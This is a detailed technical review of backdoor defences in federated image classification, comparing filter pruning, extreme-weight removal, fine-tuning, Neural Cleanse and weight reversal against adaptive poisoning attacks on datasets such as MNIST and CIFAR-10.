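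Lian and colleagues found no repaired model that lost the complete trigger but kept a piece that worked at least half the time. However, the repair that weakened the complete trigger was Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and retrains the model to ignore it. Pruning did not weaken the complete trigger, so those tests could not show whether pruning leaves individual pieces working.

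(Their review lists the 2020 paper among defences with no identified test on a split trigger. The CIFAR-10 experiment is such a test.)

### A second test of pruning by activation on CIFAR-10

The pruning test by Lian and colleagues resembles the CIFAR-10 experiment, but the server ranked the filters itself, using 100 clean images. It removed the least active filters from the last convolutional stage until clean accuracy dropped by more than one point, restored the last filter removed, and then fine-tuned the model on the same images. Four of the 100 clients were malicious. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned each model without pruning it. These are the mean attack success rates over five runs.

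| Network and trigger | No repair | Pruning and fine-tuning | Fine-tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, complete | 81.1% | 83.3% | 83.2% |
| VGG-11, split | 75.4% | 80.2% | 80.4% |
| ResNet-18, complete | 87.0% | 85.6% | 86.0% |
| ResNet-18, split | 86.4% | 85.9% | 86.4% |

Pruning made almost no difference, whether or not the attackers had split the trigger. The repaired models lost about five points of clean accuracy, but fine-tuning alone reduced it by nearly as much, so pruning was not the main cause.

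These results look much worse than those of Wu and colleagues, who nearly removed four of nine CIFAR-10 backdoors. But Lian and colleagues used only one target class, birds, and pruning also failed for birds in Wu and colleagues' earlier experiment, where attack success stayed at 73.3%. Lian and colleagues might have had some successes with other targets.

If the server measured accuracy on the same 100 images, a couple of chance mistakes could also have ended the pruning early. Client rankings would not have fixed this, because the server would still have needed a reliable measure of accuracy to decide when to stop.

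## What extreme-weight removal and fine-tuning add

In the abstract of their revised paper, Wu and colleagues report that attack success on CIFAR-10 fell by more than 70 percentage points, while clean accuracy fell by less than 2 points. Pruning accounts for only a little over half of the fall in attack success. The rest comes from extreme-weight removal, in which the server sets unusually large weights to zero. In the full method, clients also fine-tune the pruned model, and attack success then falls by a smaller 54.9 points.

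### Setting extreme weights to zero

After pruning, the server computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the weights in the last convolutional layer. It then chooses a number $\Delta$, keeps every weight $w$ that satisfies

$$\mu - \Delta\sigma \le w \le \mu + \Delta\sigma$$

and sets the others to zero. For example, if the mean is 0, the standard deviation is 0.05 and $\Delta$ is 3, the limits are −0.15 and 0.15. A weight of 0.14 stays as it is, while a weight of 0.40 becomes 0, not 0.15.

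A smaller $\Delta$ removes more weights. The server starts with a large $\Delta$, such as 5, and lowers it in steps until clean accuracy falls below a threshold. As in the pruning step, the published pseudocode wrongly returns the first model that fails the accuracy test.

The papers do not specify whether the zeros in pruned filters count towards $\mu$ and $\sigma$. If the server has pruned 35 of 50 filters, 70% of the layer's weights are zero, and including them nearly halves $\sigma$. A limit of $3\sigma$ is then only about 1.6 times the standard deviation of the surviving weights.

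If the server has a validation set, dishonest clients can influence this step only through the weights they helped to train.

### Why a backdoor might need large weights

Wu and colleagues argue that more filters support the correct answer than support the backdoor, at least after pruning has removed the redundant ones. The few backdoor filters can then outweigh the many correct ones only through extreme weights or extreme inputs. The server limits the inputs by normalising them.

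Suppose $h$ honest filters each add $g$ to the score of the true class, and $b$ backdoor filters each add $s$ to the score of the attacker's class. The trigger works if

$$b\,s > h\,g, \quad\text{or}\quad s > \frac{h}{b}\,g$$

Each backdoor filter has to contribute more than six times as much as an honest one when there are 12 honest filters and two backdoor filters, but only slightly more when there are 12 of each.

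The argument can fail even when there are few backdoor filters, because a filter's contribution is roughly the product of the signal from the previous layer, the filter's own weights, and the weights that later layers apply to its output. If each is about 1.8 times its usual size, the filter contributes about six times as much, and its weights need not look extreme. The server checks only the weights of the last convolutional layer.

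Extreme-weight removal can also miss a filter whose weights are all moderately large. If every weight in a filter is two standard deviations from zero and $\Delta$ is 3, the server removes none of them, although the filter can respond about twice as strongly as a typical one. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* avoids this problem by applying a similar cut-off to whole filters. The defender calculates from the weights how much each filter can amplify a change in its input, then prunes any filter whose value is too many standard deviations above its layer's mean. In a network with a BadNets backdoor, most of the filters that reacted exceptionally strongly to the trigger also scored unusually high on this measure.

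Earlier evidence that backdoor filters tend to have large weights only partly supports the argument. Li and colleagues compared them with clean filters of equal importance to the ordinary task, so a backdoor filter could be larger than those filters without being large for its layer. Two attacks, DFST and LIRA, sometimes produced backdoor filters so small that they were hard to distinguish from unused ones. Grond, the attack by Xu and colleagues, is designed to limit prominent backdoor weights during training, though its attacker controls the whole training process.

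### Fine-tuning with the attackers present

Pruning lowers clean accuracy, so the server can send the pruned model back to the clients, who train it on their own data and return updates, which the server averages as before. Wu and colleagues stopped this fine-tuning when validation accuracy no longer improved, usually after about ten rounds.

In Fine-Pruning, the defender fine-tuned the model on trusted clean data. In federated fine-tuning, the attackers also take part and can train on triggered images again, so attack success rises along with clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues therefore remove extreme weights last, after fine-tuning.

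The server also has to keep the pruned filters out of the model during these rounds, because otherwise a malicious client could return new weights for them. In the 2020 version, Wu and colleagues describe pruning as a change to the network's structure, which would prevent this.

### Results with and without fine-tuning

The table gives mean clean accuracy followed by mean attack success, both in per cent.

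| Dataset | No defence | Pruning, then weight removal | Pruning, fine-tuning, then weight removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.3 / 99.7 | 94.4 / 8.4 | 96.9 / 4.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.1 / 99.7 | 82.5 / 1.9 | 86.4 / 6.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.4 / 87.6 | 71.1 / 13.0 | 71.5 / 32.7 |

Pruning alone left mean attack success at 23.6% on Fashion-MNIST and 46.6% on CIFAR-10. Removing extreme weights from the pruned models lowered it to 1.9% and 13.0%, and reduced clean accuracy by less than one percentage point on either dataset. This step helped most where pruning had failed. On Fashion-MNIST, it reduced attack success from 93.6% to 0.2% when the target was shirts and from 87.7% to 3.2% when the target was bags.

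The same subtraction is not possible for the MNIST results because Wu and colleagues tested pruning alone on a different set of trained models, as the differing accuracies before any defence show. The means also hide some failures. After pruning and weight removal, attack success was still above 10% for five of the 18 pairs of digits. After adding fine-tuning, it was above 10% for three pairs and reached 26.3% for 3 → 9.

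In the introduction to their revised paper, Wu and colleagues claim that the method reduces average attack success to below 2% on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The average is below 2% only on Fashion-MNIST without fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning recovered 2.5 points of clean accuracy on MNIST and 3.9 on Fashion-MNIST. It helped most with the MNIST model for 9 → 5, where pruning and weight removal had reduced accuracy from 98.5% to 86.6%. Fine-tuning raised the final accuracy to 94.6%. On MNIST it also lowered mean attack success, perhaps because a more accurate model lets the server lower $\Delta$ further before the accuracy test stops it.

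On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning raised clean accuracy by only about half a point but more than doubled attack success, from 13.0% to 32.7%. Most of the increase came from the four backdoors that pruning had nearly removed. These are the mean attack success rates for those four and for the other five.

| Target for trucks | Pruning | Pruning, then weight removal | All three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, deer, dog, ship | 7.6% | 8.7% | 47.9% |
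| Airplane, automobile, bird, frog, horse | 77.8% | 16.5% | 20.6% |

For cats, deer, dogs and ships, the backdoor was about six times as effective after the full defence as after pruning alone. Attackers whose backdoor no longer works have a large training error on their triggered images, which they can reduce during the ten rounds of fine-tuning. They may have rebuilt the backdoor across the remaining filters with weights of ordinary size. Where the backdoor survived pruning, the attackers had little left to learn, so the backdoor may have kept the large weights that the server later removed. Wu and colleagues did not examine the weights to test this explanation.

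The number of attackers probably mattered too. Four of the ten clients were malicious on CIFAR-10, compared with one in ten on Fashion-MNIST, where the backdoors that pruning had removed returned much more weakly.

A server that measures only clean accuracy would have good reason to accept the fine-tuned CIFAR-10 model, since it is slightly more accurate on clean images. *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wu, Zhu and Mitra, 2023), a later paper by three of the researchers, describes a repair without this weakness. The repair subtracts an attacker's past updates from the model and restores its accuracy without the clients' participation. But the server has to know which client was the attacker and have a record of its updates, which secure aggregation would prevent.

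Wu and colleagues also tested their defence on MNIST with 50 clients, five of them attackers, and had the server randomly pick between 5 and 25 clients for each training round. They report that the number picked made little difference and that weight removal still greatly reduced attack success, but they give the results only as a plot.

### Weight removal without pruning

Wu and colleagues removed extreme weights from unpruned MNIST models to test whether pruning is necessary. They used two network sizes and the same 18 pairs of digits.

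| | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Filters in the two convolutional layers | 8 and 16 | 20 and 50 |
| Mean number of weights removed | 30 | 137 |
| Mean clean accuracy afterwards | 98.2% | 97.5% |
| Mean attack success afterwards | 3.2% | 42.5% |
| Pairs with attack success below 10% | 16 of 18 | 3 of 18 |

In the large network, attack success ranged from 0.3% to 99.2%, with many results in between, whereas pruning gave all-or-nothing results. The 2020 version states that attack success "will not decrease" in the larger network, but in the revised figures the mean fell by more than half.

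Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy. A large network has many filters that the ordinary task does not need, and a backdoor that uses enough of them can work without extreme weights. Pruning removes these spare filters, so the backdoor has to rely on the few that remain, which need large weights.

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) gives independent evidence of such redundancy. In one layer of a traffic-sign network, activating the 1% of neurons most responsive to the trigger was enough to cause the misclassification. But the researchers had to prune nearly 30% of that layer's neurons to disable the backdoor, because other neurons could still activate it.

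Differences in how many weights the server removed weaken the comparison between the small and large networks. If both used filters of the same height and width, the large network's second layer had 7.8 times as many weights as the small network's, but the server removed only 4.6 times as many from it. The share removed from the small network was therefore about 1.7 times as large, which could explain part of the small network's better result.

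The case for combining pruning with weight removal has a similar problem, because the methods were not compared at equal clean accuracy. On MNIST, mean attack success was 72% after pruning alone by rank averaging, 42.5% after weight removal alone and 8.4% after both. But mean clean accuracy was 97.5% after weight removal alone and 94.4% after both. If the server had lowered $\Delta$ until weight removal alone reduced clean accuracy to 94.4%, attack success might have fallen well below 42.5%.

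The experiment with five trigger sizes comes closer to that. The backdoor in each of the five models makes it misread a 9 as a 1. Wu and colleagues fixed $\Delta$ at 3, which removed 131 to 139 weights from each pruned model. Pruning had left four of the backdoors working at least 96.9% of the time. Weight removal reduced their success rates as follows.

| Pixels in trigger | Clean accuracy, pruning only | Clean accuracy after weight removal | Attack success after weight removal |
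|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.3% | 97.2% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 96.6% | 97.0% | 34.8% |
| 5 | 97.0% | 95.2% | 1.4% |
| 7 | 96.2% | 96.8% | 32.9% |

When the server removed 135 weights from an unpruned network of the same size with the same 9 → 1 task, the trigger still worked 90.6% of the time. Removing a similar number of weights weakened the backdoor much more after pruning, even though pruning alone had barely weakened it. This is the best support in the papers for the redundancy explanation, but it compares four pruned models with only one unpruned model. The unpruned model also had higher clean accuracy, at 97.9%, than any of the four.

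Wu and colleagues expect that a better choice of $\Delta$ would have reduced the three-pixel and seven-pixel backdoors further. In their revised paper, they recommend "increasing" $\Delta$, but the server would have to decrease it to get this effect.

All the tests of weight removal alone used MNIST, so they don't show how much pruning contributes on CIFAR-10. Measuring that would require applying the same weight removal to pruned and unpruned CIFAR-10 models.

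### An attacker who avoids extreme weights

An attacker who knows about weight removal can apply the same limits during its own training, so that the server has no extreme weights to remove. Wu and colleagues tested this and report that pruning significantly weakened the attack. They reason that a backdoor without large weights has to use many dormant filters, which pruning then removes.

This fits the redundancy argument, and it would mean that an attacker who evades one step becomes more vulnerable to the other. However, neither version of the paper gives an attack success rate, a dataset or the limit the attacker placed on its weights. The reasoning also assumes that the extra filters are dormant on clean images. A backdoor could instead be spread over many filters that are active on clean images and have weights of ordinary size. Neither pruning nor weight removal would single out those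 filters.

### The comparison with Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse repairs a model by reconstructing the trigger. For each class, the defender searches for the smallest change that makes clean images from all other classes look like that class to the model. The search adjusts a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$, whose values between 0 and 1 determine how far the pattern replaces each pixel of an image $x$:

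$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,p$$

For each class, the defender searches for a mask and pattern that minimise the model's error in assigning the altered image $x'$ to that class, plus a penalty on the size of the mask. If one class needs a much smaller mask than the others, the defender treats that mask and pattern as the trigger. The defender then adds the trigger to correctly labelled images and trains the model on them so that it learns to ignore the trigger.

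Wu and colleagues compared Neural Cleanse with their full three-step method. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then attack success, in per cent.

| Dataset | Neural Cleanse | Wu and colleagues' full method |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.0 / 3.8 | 96.9 / 4.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.8 / 94.7 | 86.4 / 6.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.7 / 47.9 | 71.5 / 32.7 |

The full method did better overall than Neural Cleanse, but the attacks did not suit Neural Cleanse, whose standard search looks for a trigger that works on images of every class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) lists this as an assumption of trigger-reconstruction methods. Wu and colleagues' triggers had to work on only one victim class, so there may have been no small mask that changes images of every other class to the target class.

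Wang and colleagues had anticipated such backdoors and proposed searching each pair of victim and target classes separately. With ten classes, this takes 90 searches instead of 10. They found that it detected and removed a one-pair backdoor on MNIST. Wu and colleagues describe their Neural Cleanse settings in some detail but do not mention the pairwise search. If they used the standard version, the 94.7% on Fashion-MNIST may only result from searching for the wrong kind of trigger.

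In other respects the comparison favoured Neural Cleanse. Wu and colleagues gave it the test set as clean data, which a federated server would not normally have. They also tried several learning rates and kept the result with the lowest attack success, which a defender without the trigger could not do. However, selecting on attack success alone may have lowered clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues had reported 97.7% clean accuracy and 0.6% attack success after unlearning a backdoor that worked on every class of MNIST, both better than the 93% and 3.8% in this comparison.

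The comparison therefore does not show which method is better. Neither does Lian and colleagues' later result in favour of Neural Cleanse, because they tested pruning without extreme-weight removal.

### Running time

Wu and colleagues recorded only time but present it as a measure of energy consumption, and they show the results in a chart without giving numbers in the text. Fine-tuning took slightly longer for more complex models and tasks. It would add about ten rounds to the 30 or so used to train the MNIST models, an increase of roughly a third. It is also the only step of the defence that requires clients to compute gradients.

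For weight removal, the server calculates a mean and a standard deviation and tests the model once for each value of $\Delta$. Lowering $\Delta$ from 5 to 0.5 in steps of 0.5 takes ten tests. The running time of weight removal depended only on the model's complexity.

### Penalising large weights during training

Wu and colleagues also tried to stop large weights from forming in the first place. An L2 penalty adds the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$, to the error that training minimises:

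$$L' = L + \lambda \sum_j w_j^2$$

Each training step then shrinks every penalised weight in proportion to its size, so the largest weights shrink most. Penalising all layers could damage clean accuracy, so Wu and colleagues penalised only the last convolutional layer. They tested penalty coefficients of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on MNIST, with ten clients holding three digits each and an attacker that amplified its updates threefold.

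A large enough coefficient made the backdoor much harder to establish, but it also lowered clean accuracy. The results again appear only in a plot. The papers do not specify whether the attacker applied the penalty to its own training, which matters because the server cannot force a malicious client to do so. The server could instead shrink the layer's weights itself after each round of averaging, but Wu and colleagues did not test that.

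## Tests with attacks designed to survive defences

Wu and colleagues ran their main experiments against attackers who used fixed triggers and did not try to protect the backdoor from pruning. Later researchers tested pruning against attackers who chose where in the network to put the backdoor so that it would survive honest training or a defence.

### Three attacks against repeated pruning

Fang and Chen tested FedMV, their variant of the defence, against three attacks. The distributed attack splits the trigger among several clients. Neurotoxin puts the backdoor in weights that honest clients seldom change. Fang and Chen's own attack, F3BA, hides the backdoor in a small share of the weights that matter least to the ordinary task and adapts the trigger to the model.

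Four of the 20 clients were malicious. The server picked each round's participants at random, so the number of attackers varied between rounds. The model was a plain network with two convolutional layers for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 for Tiny-ImageNet.

All three attacks succeeded on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, the distributed attack and Neurotoxin faded as training continued, and only F3BA persisted. The results with pruning appear as curves, and the text gives no attack success rates for them.

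Pruning probably didn't cause the two attacks to fade. In their appendix, Fang and Chen report that the distributed attack also failed on Tiny-ImageNet when the server used no defence. They attribute the decline of both attacks to honest updates outweighing malicious ones. The backdoor survived in the other four combinations of attack and dataset.

One malicious client in five is a large share, which helps the attacker. In a separate test without a defence, Fang and Chen used 100 clients, four of them malicious, and picked 40 per round. After 100 rounds on CIFAR-10, F3BA's trigger worked 75% of the time and the distributed attack's trigger worked 24% of the time. F3BA had reached 99% with one attacker among ten clients, all taking part in every round.

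F3BA's success against pruning makes sense because the attack uses unimportant weights, while the defence removes unimportant filters. A weight can matter little even when its filter matters a lot. If a filter has 400 weights and ordinary images activate it strongly, a few of those weights can serve the backdoor without lowering the filter's rank. F3BA also changes weights throughout the network, while the server prunes only the last convolutional layer.

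### The cost when nobody attacks

Fang and Chen compared FedMV with five other defences that act during training. FedDF and FedRAD train the global model to imitate the clients' combined predictions. Bulyan and DeepSight exclude suspicious updates, and Robust LR reverses the parts of the update where too few clients agree on the direction. The table gives clean accuracy with no attacker present.

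| Defence | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.70% | 37.80% |
| FedDF | 70.03% | 37.03% |
| FedRAD | 68.55% | 35.89% |
| Robust LR | 65.57% | 33.15% |
| DeepSight | 64.32% | 31.08% |
| FedMV | 63.28% | 32.06% |
| Bulyan | 61.01% | 28.90% |

FedMV lowered accuracy by 8.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 on Tiny-ImageNet. Only Bulyan lowered it more on both datasets, but Bulyan at least offered some protection. With two attackers among 20 clients, it held F3BA's success rate to about 10% on CIFAR-10, although with four attackers the rate reached 61% after 100 rounds. Fang and Chen recommend Bulyan, or a defence that adds random noise to the model, to anyone who can accept the loss of accuracy.

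The drop in accuracy is also far larger than the 1.3 points that Wu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models lost from pruning and extreme-weight removal combined. Those models started from almost the same accuracy.

### How much of the cost comes from pruning filters?

FedMV prunes filters and, every few rounds, also removes extreme weights. Fang and Chen saw clean accuracy drop suddenly in some rounds. They attribute these drops to the weight removal, because some of the large weights were important for the ordinary task.

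The original method checks accuracy as it tightens the limit on weights, but the description of FedMV includes no such check. If the server applies a fixed limit on a schedule, honest clients can rebuild the large weights that the task needs between prunings, and the server will remove them again a few rounds later. Accuracy would then fall and recover repeatedly, and the reported accuracy would depend partly on the round in which it was measured.

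So at least part of the 8.4 points comes from weight removal. Fang and Chen also blame the choice of parameters to prune, which they say cannot precisely target the backdoor, but they report no run with filter pruning alone. Their appendix does not give the share of filters pruned, the limit on weights or the interval between removals. Without those settings, nobody can divide the 8.4 points between the two steps or repeat the test exactly.

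A literal reading of their description suggests that the server removed the *most* active filters, which would explain a large loss of accuracy and a surviving backdoor. There is some reason to doubt that the program did this. In the plain CIFAR-10 network, a pruned filter outputs zero, so it has the lowest activation the next time clients rank the layer. Honest training does not revive it, because the gradient through ReLU is also zero.

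A server that repeatedly prunes the least active tenth of the layer therefore keeps pruning the same filters, and the damage does not grow. A server that prunes the most active tenth removes new filters each time, so after ten prunings the layer is empty and the network can only guess, which gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. FedMV kept 63% accuracy, so the server probably pruned the least active filters as intended, unless it pruned very few.

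In ResNet-18, pruning filters in the last convolutional layer would not remove a backdoor signal that travels through the shortcut around that layer. The network adds the shortcut's values to the layer's output, so pruning a filter removes only the layer's own contribution to the channel. Fang and Chen do not describe any adjustment for this.

### Pruning during training or after it

FedMV prunes while training continues, whereas the original defence prunes once at the end, so these results are limited evidence about the original. Attackers can use the rounds after pruning to repair their backdoor. When Wu and colleagues let attackers take part in just ten rounds of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, mean attack success more than doubled.

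Fang and Chen therefore showed that pruning during training, with their settings, does not stop these attacks. A single pruning after training would give the attackers no later round in which to recover. F3BA might still survive it, because scattered weights in busy filters are as hard to prune after training as during it. In earlier CIFAR-10 tests by Wu and colleagues, the distributed attack survived a single pruning for about half the target classes.

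### A backdoor in redundant weights

*Towards Practical Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning Systems* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that puts the backdoor in weights that training rarely changes, so that honest updates are less likely to overwrite it. The paper calls these weights "redundant neurons" and identifies them by how little their values have changed over recent rounds. Dormancy instead depends on how strongly a whole filter responds to images, so a very active filter may still contain redundant weights that stopped changing early in training.

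Shi and colleagues expected pruning to be a suitable defence against this attack and tested it. They used Fine-Pruning, the centralised method, with one client's data in place of a trusted validation set. The defender measured average activations on that data and pruned the least active filters first. They left out the fine-tuning step because training on one client's data badly reduced accuracy. Only one client's data determined the pruning order, so the experiment did not test rank averaging across clients.

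Ten clients, one of them malicious, trained a large network called Inception v3 to detect eye disease in images of the retina. The attack success rate dropped sharply once the defender had pruned more than 40% of the neurons. A comparison backdoor that used the whole network was less sensitive to pruning, which fits the argument from spare capacity.

Clean accuracy fell noticeably as well, and Shi and colleagues judged the loss too large to accept. They show the results only in a plot and give no figures in the text for clean accuracy or attack success at any level of pruning, so readers cannot tell from the text how much accuracy the defender had lost by the time the backdoor failed.

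Liu and colleagues had pruned more than two-thirds of a layer with little loss of accuracy. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the defender's limited data, which makes the average activations inaccurate, especially when clients hold different kinds of images. They distributed the retinal images evenly in this experiment, so uneven data cannot be the reason here. A small sample or the choice of layers could explain the difference, since Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer and Shi and colleagues do not specify where they pruned.

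If limited data caused the loss of accuracy, averaging rankings from all the clients should help. Ten clients with equal shares have ten times as many images as one, so their average ranking would be less likely to mark a useful filter for pruning by chance. The experiment therefore supports rank averaging more than it counts against it, but it does not show how much accuracy the extra rankings would preserve.

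Shi and colleagues also report no attempt to adapt the attack to pruning, although they did adapt it to a server that takes the median of the clients' updates. That modification raised the attack's success rate against the median defence from about a third to 85%. An attacker adapting to pruning would face a trade-off, at least where rarely changed weights lie in dormant filters. Placing the backdoor in those filters would protect it from honest training but expose it to pruning, and placing it in active filters would do the reverse.

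Removing extreme weights might also have stopped this attack. Shi and colleagues note that the weights carrying the backdoor can be large, so deleting the smallest weights, a common way to compress a network, would not remove it. They did not test deleting the largest weights.

### What the test of a pruning-aware attacker covered

Wu and colleagues considered attackers who expect pruning, and reported that these attackers had almost no influence on the defence. But the attackers, who made up 10% of the clients, only sent false rankings.

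The pruning-aware attack of Liu and colleagues uses filters that ordinary images also activate. Every honest client then ranks those filters highly, so the attacker does not need to submit false rankings. Testing the defence against false rankings therefore cannot show whether it would remove such a backdoor.

The ordinary MNIST experiments are more informative on this point. Most of the backdoors survived rank averaging, perhaps because they used the same filters as clean images, although the attacker had not tried to make them do so. If a backdoor already survives pruning based on honest rankings, false rankings cannot make the outcome much worse. The finding that false rankings had "almost no influence" is therefore meaningful only for backdoors that honest rankings would have removed, and the papers do not specify which backdoors the test used.

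An attacker with a tenth of the clients does not control all the training, but it can replace most of the global model with its own by amplifying its update late in training. It could prepare its model so that the backdoor uses filters it has chosen.

The attacker's harder task is to find filters that the other clients use. An attacker with images of only three digits can measure activations only for those three. A filter that responds strongly to 7s seems safe from pruning to an attacker who has 7s, but if seven of the ten clients have none, its mean rank may be low enough for the server to prune it. The attacker would do better with filters that respond to strokes common to all the digits. Averaging ranks over clients with different data therefore makes it harder, but not impossible, for the attacker to choose filters that survive pruning.

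The test also provides little evidence about larger groups of attackers. In Fang and Chen's experiments, attackers controlled 20% of the clients. The backdoors survived, apparently without false rankings, since the description of the attacks doesn't include any.

### Larger updates and removal defences

*Hammer and Anvil* offers a general argument that any defence based only on repairing the model will fail against an attacker who knows about it. The argument depends on how far malicious updates lie from honest ones. Writing $\bar u_h$ for the average honest update, $\bar u_m$ for the average malicious update and $\mathbb{E}$ for the expected value, this distance is

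$$\delta = \left\lVert \mathbb{E}[\bar u_h] - \mathbb{E}[\bar u_m] \right\rVert_2$$

Defences that screen or limit updates work best when $\delta$ is large, because the malicious updates then stand out, while defences that repair the finished model work best when $\delta$ is small, because the backdoor has changed the model little. An attacker who faces only one type can adjust $\delta$ accordingly. For example, an attacker who faces only repair sends larger updates, so that undoing them would also ruin the model's clean accuracy.

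*Hammer and Anvil* lists as broken a 2020 defence that it calls "Fine-tune & Prune", apparently the method of Wu and colleagues. The researchers did not run this defence. They had already broken a fine-tuning method and expected the combination to do no better, arguing that fine-tuning and pruning are both forms of repair and share the same weakness.

In the fine-tuning test, the server retrained a ResNet-18 model on 2,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. One attacker among 20 clients still achieved 87.5% attack success, and eight achieved 98.7%. The attackers had unusual advantages, because they knew the defence's settings and saw every honest update before sending their own. The same fine-tuning removed a simple backdoor planted by a single attacker who did not adapt.

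The step from fine-tuning to pruning is weaker. The paper defines repair by a formula that fits only fine-tuning. If $w$ is the backdoored model, $T(w,f)$ is the result of training it on clean data $f$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, the repaired model is

$$w' = (1-\gamma)\,w + \gamma\,T(w,f)$$

Suppose an attacker has shifted a weight by $b$ from $w^*$, the value to which clean training would return it. If a repair removes a fraction $\gamma$ of the shift, the weight becomes $w^* + (1-\gamma)b$, so doubling the shift doubles what remains. Pruning instead sets every weight in the filter to zero, whatever the size of $b$. Larger updates therefore protect a backdoor from pruning only if they also spread it to filters that the server keeps.

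Larger updates may also create extreme weights, and *Hammer and Anvil* does not discuss the step that removes them. Wu and colleagues amplified their attackers' updates, and the full method still weakened the backdoors considerably, though less on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Those attackers did not tune the amplification to defeat the repair, so the full method remains untested against the attacker assumed in the theory.

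As a remedy, *Hammer and Anvil* proposes screening the updates first and repairing the model afterwards. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with eight attackers among 20 clients. FLAME groups updates by direction, limits their size and adds noise, while Multi-Metrics scores them by several measures of distance.

| Screening method | Attack success, screening only | Attack success, screening and fine-tuning | Clean accuracy, both steps |
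|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 98.3% | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum | 100.0% | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | 99.3% | 35.5% | 79.6% |

The paper calls these three combinations undefeated by its threshold of 50% attack success, but a trigger that works a third of the time would still be a serious fault in many systems. Clean accuracy was 84.6% without a defence, and the three combinations lowered it by between 5 and 10 points. Among the other pairings, norm clipping with fine-tuning failed against four attackers, and two median-based methods with fine-tuning failed against two.

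Wu and colleagues also suggest combining their repair with defences that act during training. Client rankings could then replace the server's clean images in choosing what to repair. However, the server would have to see individual updates to screen them, which secure aggregation prevents. It is also doubtful that pruning would be strong enough for the repair step. In Lian and colleagues' tests, pruning followed by fine-tuning had almost no effect on CIFAR-10 backdoors, even though the attackers had not adapted to pruning.

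## Comparisons with other ways of treating rarely active neurons

If a backdoor still works after pruning, the ranking may have missed the filters that carry it, or deleting the filters it found may not have been enough. Tests of pruning alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, but it can help to compare pruning with a defence that picks neurons by the same measure and does something other than delete them.

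In *FLAIN* (Ding, Yang and Huang, 2025), the server repairs the model after training, as in Wu and colleagues' method, but finds the rarely active neurons itself with a small set of clean images. It then reverses the changes that training made to their weights.

### Reversing weight changes

The repair acts on the first fully connected layer, which receives the output of the convolutional layers after ReLU. Writing $x_i$ for the layer's $i$-th input, $w_i$ for the column of weights that multiplies it and $b$ for the layer's constants, the layer computes

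$$H(x) = b + \sum_i x_i\, w_i$$

The server stores the initial weights $w_i^0$ before training starts. When training ends, it subtracts them from the final weights to get the total change $\Delta w_i$. It then runs its clean images through the model, computes the average $\bar x_i$ of each input, and sets

$$w_i^* = \begin{cases} w_i^0 - \Delta w_i & \text{if } \bar x_i \le \lambda \\ w_i^0 + \Delta w_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

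For a quiet input, a weight that started at 0.02 and rose to 0.30 during training becomes −0.26. Pruning would make it 0.

The threshold $\lambda$ starts just above the smallest average input and rises in steps of 0.0001. After each step, the server measures accuracy on its clean images, and it stops once the total drop in accuracy reaches a limit of at most 3.5 percentage points. Wu and colleagues' rule limits only the drop at each step. Finally, the server rescales the layer's weights to their original overall size, without testing accuracy again.

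Ding and colleagues gave the server 60 clean images per class for CIFAR-10 and 20 per class for the simpler datasets, but a federated server may not have even that many.

### Deletion and reversal compared

For comparison, Ding and colleagues also pruned the low-activation inputs to the same layer. Four of ten clients were malicious, and 30% of their data was poisoned. The trigger made the model mistake class 0 for class 5, 6 or 7.

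With evenly distributed data, pruning left attack success at 0.2% or less on MNIST and 0.3% or less on EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten digits and letters. Reversal left it at zero on both. The methods differed much more on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

| Dataset, victim → target | Pruning, even data | Reversal, even data | Pruning, uneven data | Reversal, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirt → sandal | 0.2% | 0% | 56.0% | 0.5% |
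| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirt → shirt | 54.4% | 0.6% | 68.5% | 3.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirt → sneaker | 3.8% | 0% | 77.0% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, airplane → dog | 84.1% | 0.1% | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10, airplane → frog | 14.5% | 0% | 88.6% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10, airplane → horse | 65.3% | 0.3% | 92.2% | 1.7% |

For the uneven split, the experimenters drew each client's mixture of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random proportions. They also switched to the distributed attack, so the table doesn't show whether uneven data or the split trigger made pruning less effective. On MNIST and EMNIST, pruning still left attack success at 3% or less.

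Stopping too early does not explain pruning's failures on CIFAR-10. With even data, pruning lowered clean accuracy by 0.6, 1.4 and 4.2 points for the three targets, compared with 0.5, 1.1 and 2.6 for reversal. With uneven data, pruning cost between 4.5 and 7 points and reversal less than 5. Pruning was more destructive in every case and removed much less of the backdoor. (The paper's text puts reversal's average loss with even data at 0.6%, but the figures in its own table average 1.4 points.)

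Pruning worked better when there were fewer attackers. In a test with 20 clients, it reduced attack success on CIFAR-10 when 10% of the clients were malicious, but it also lowered accuracy substantially, and it worked less well as the malicious share rose towards 50%. Reversal kept attack success near zero across this range. Wu and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 tests, in which pruning failed for about half the targets, also had a high share of attackers, with four among ten clients.

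### What the pruning baseline measures

This baseline tests the idea that backdoors use dormant neurons. It does not test client rankings, because the server used its own images to choose what to prune and pruned a different part of the network.

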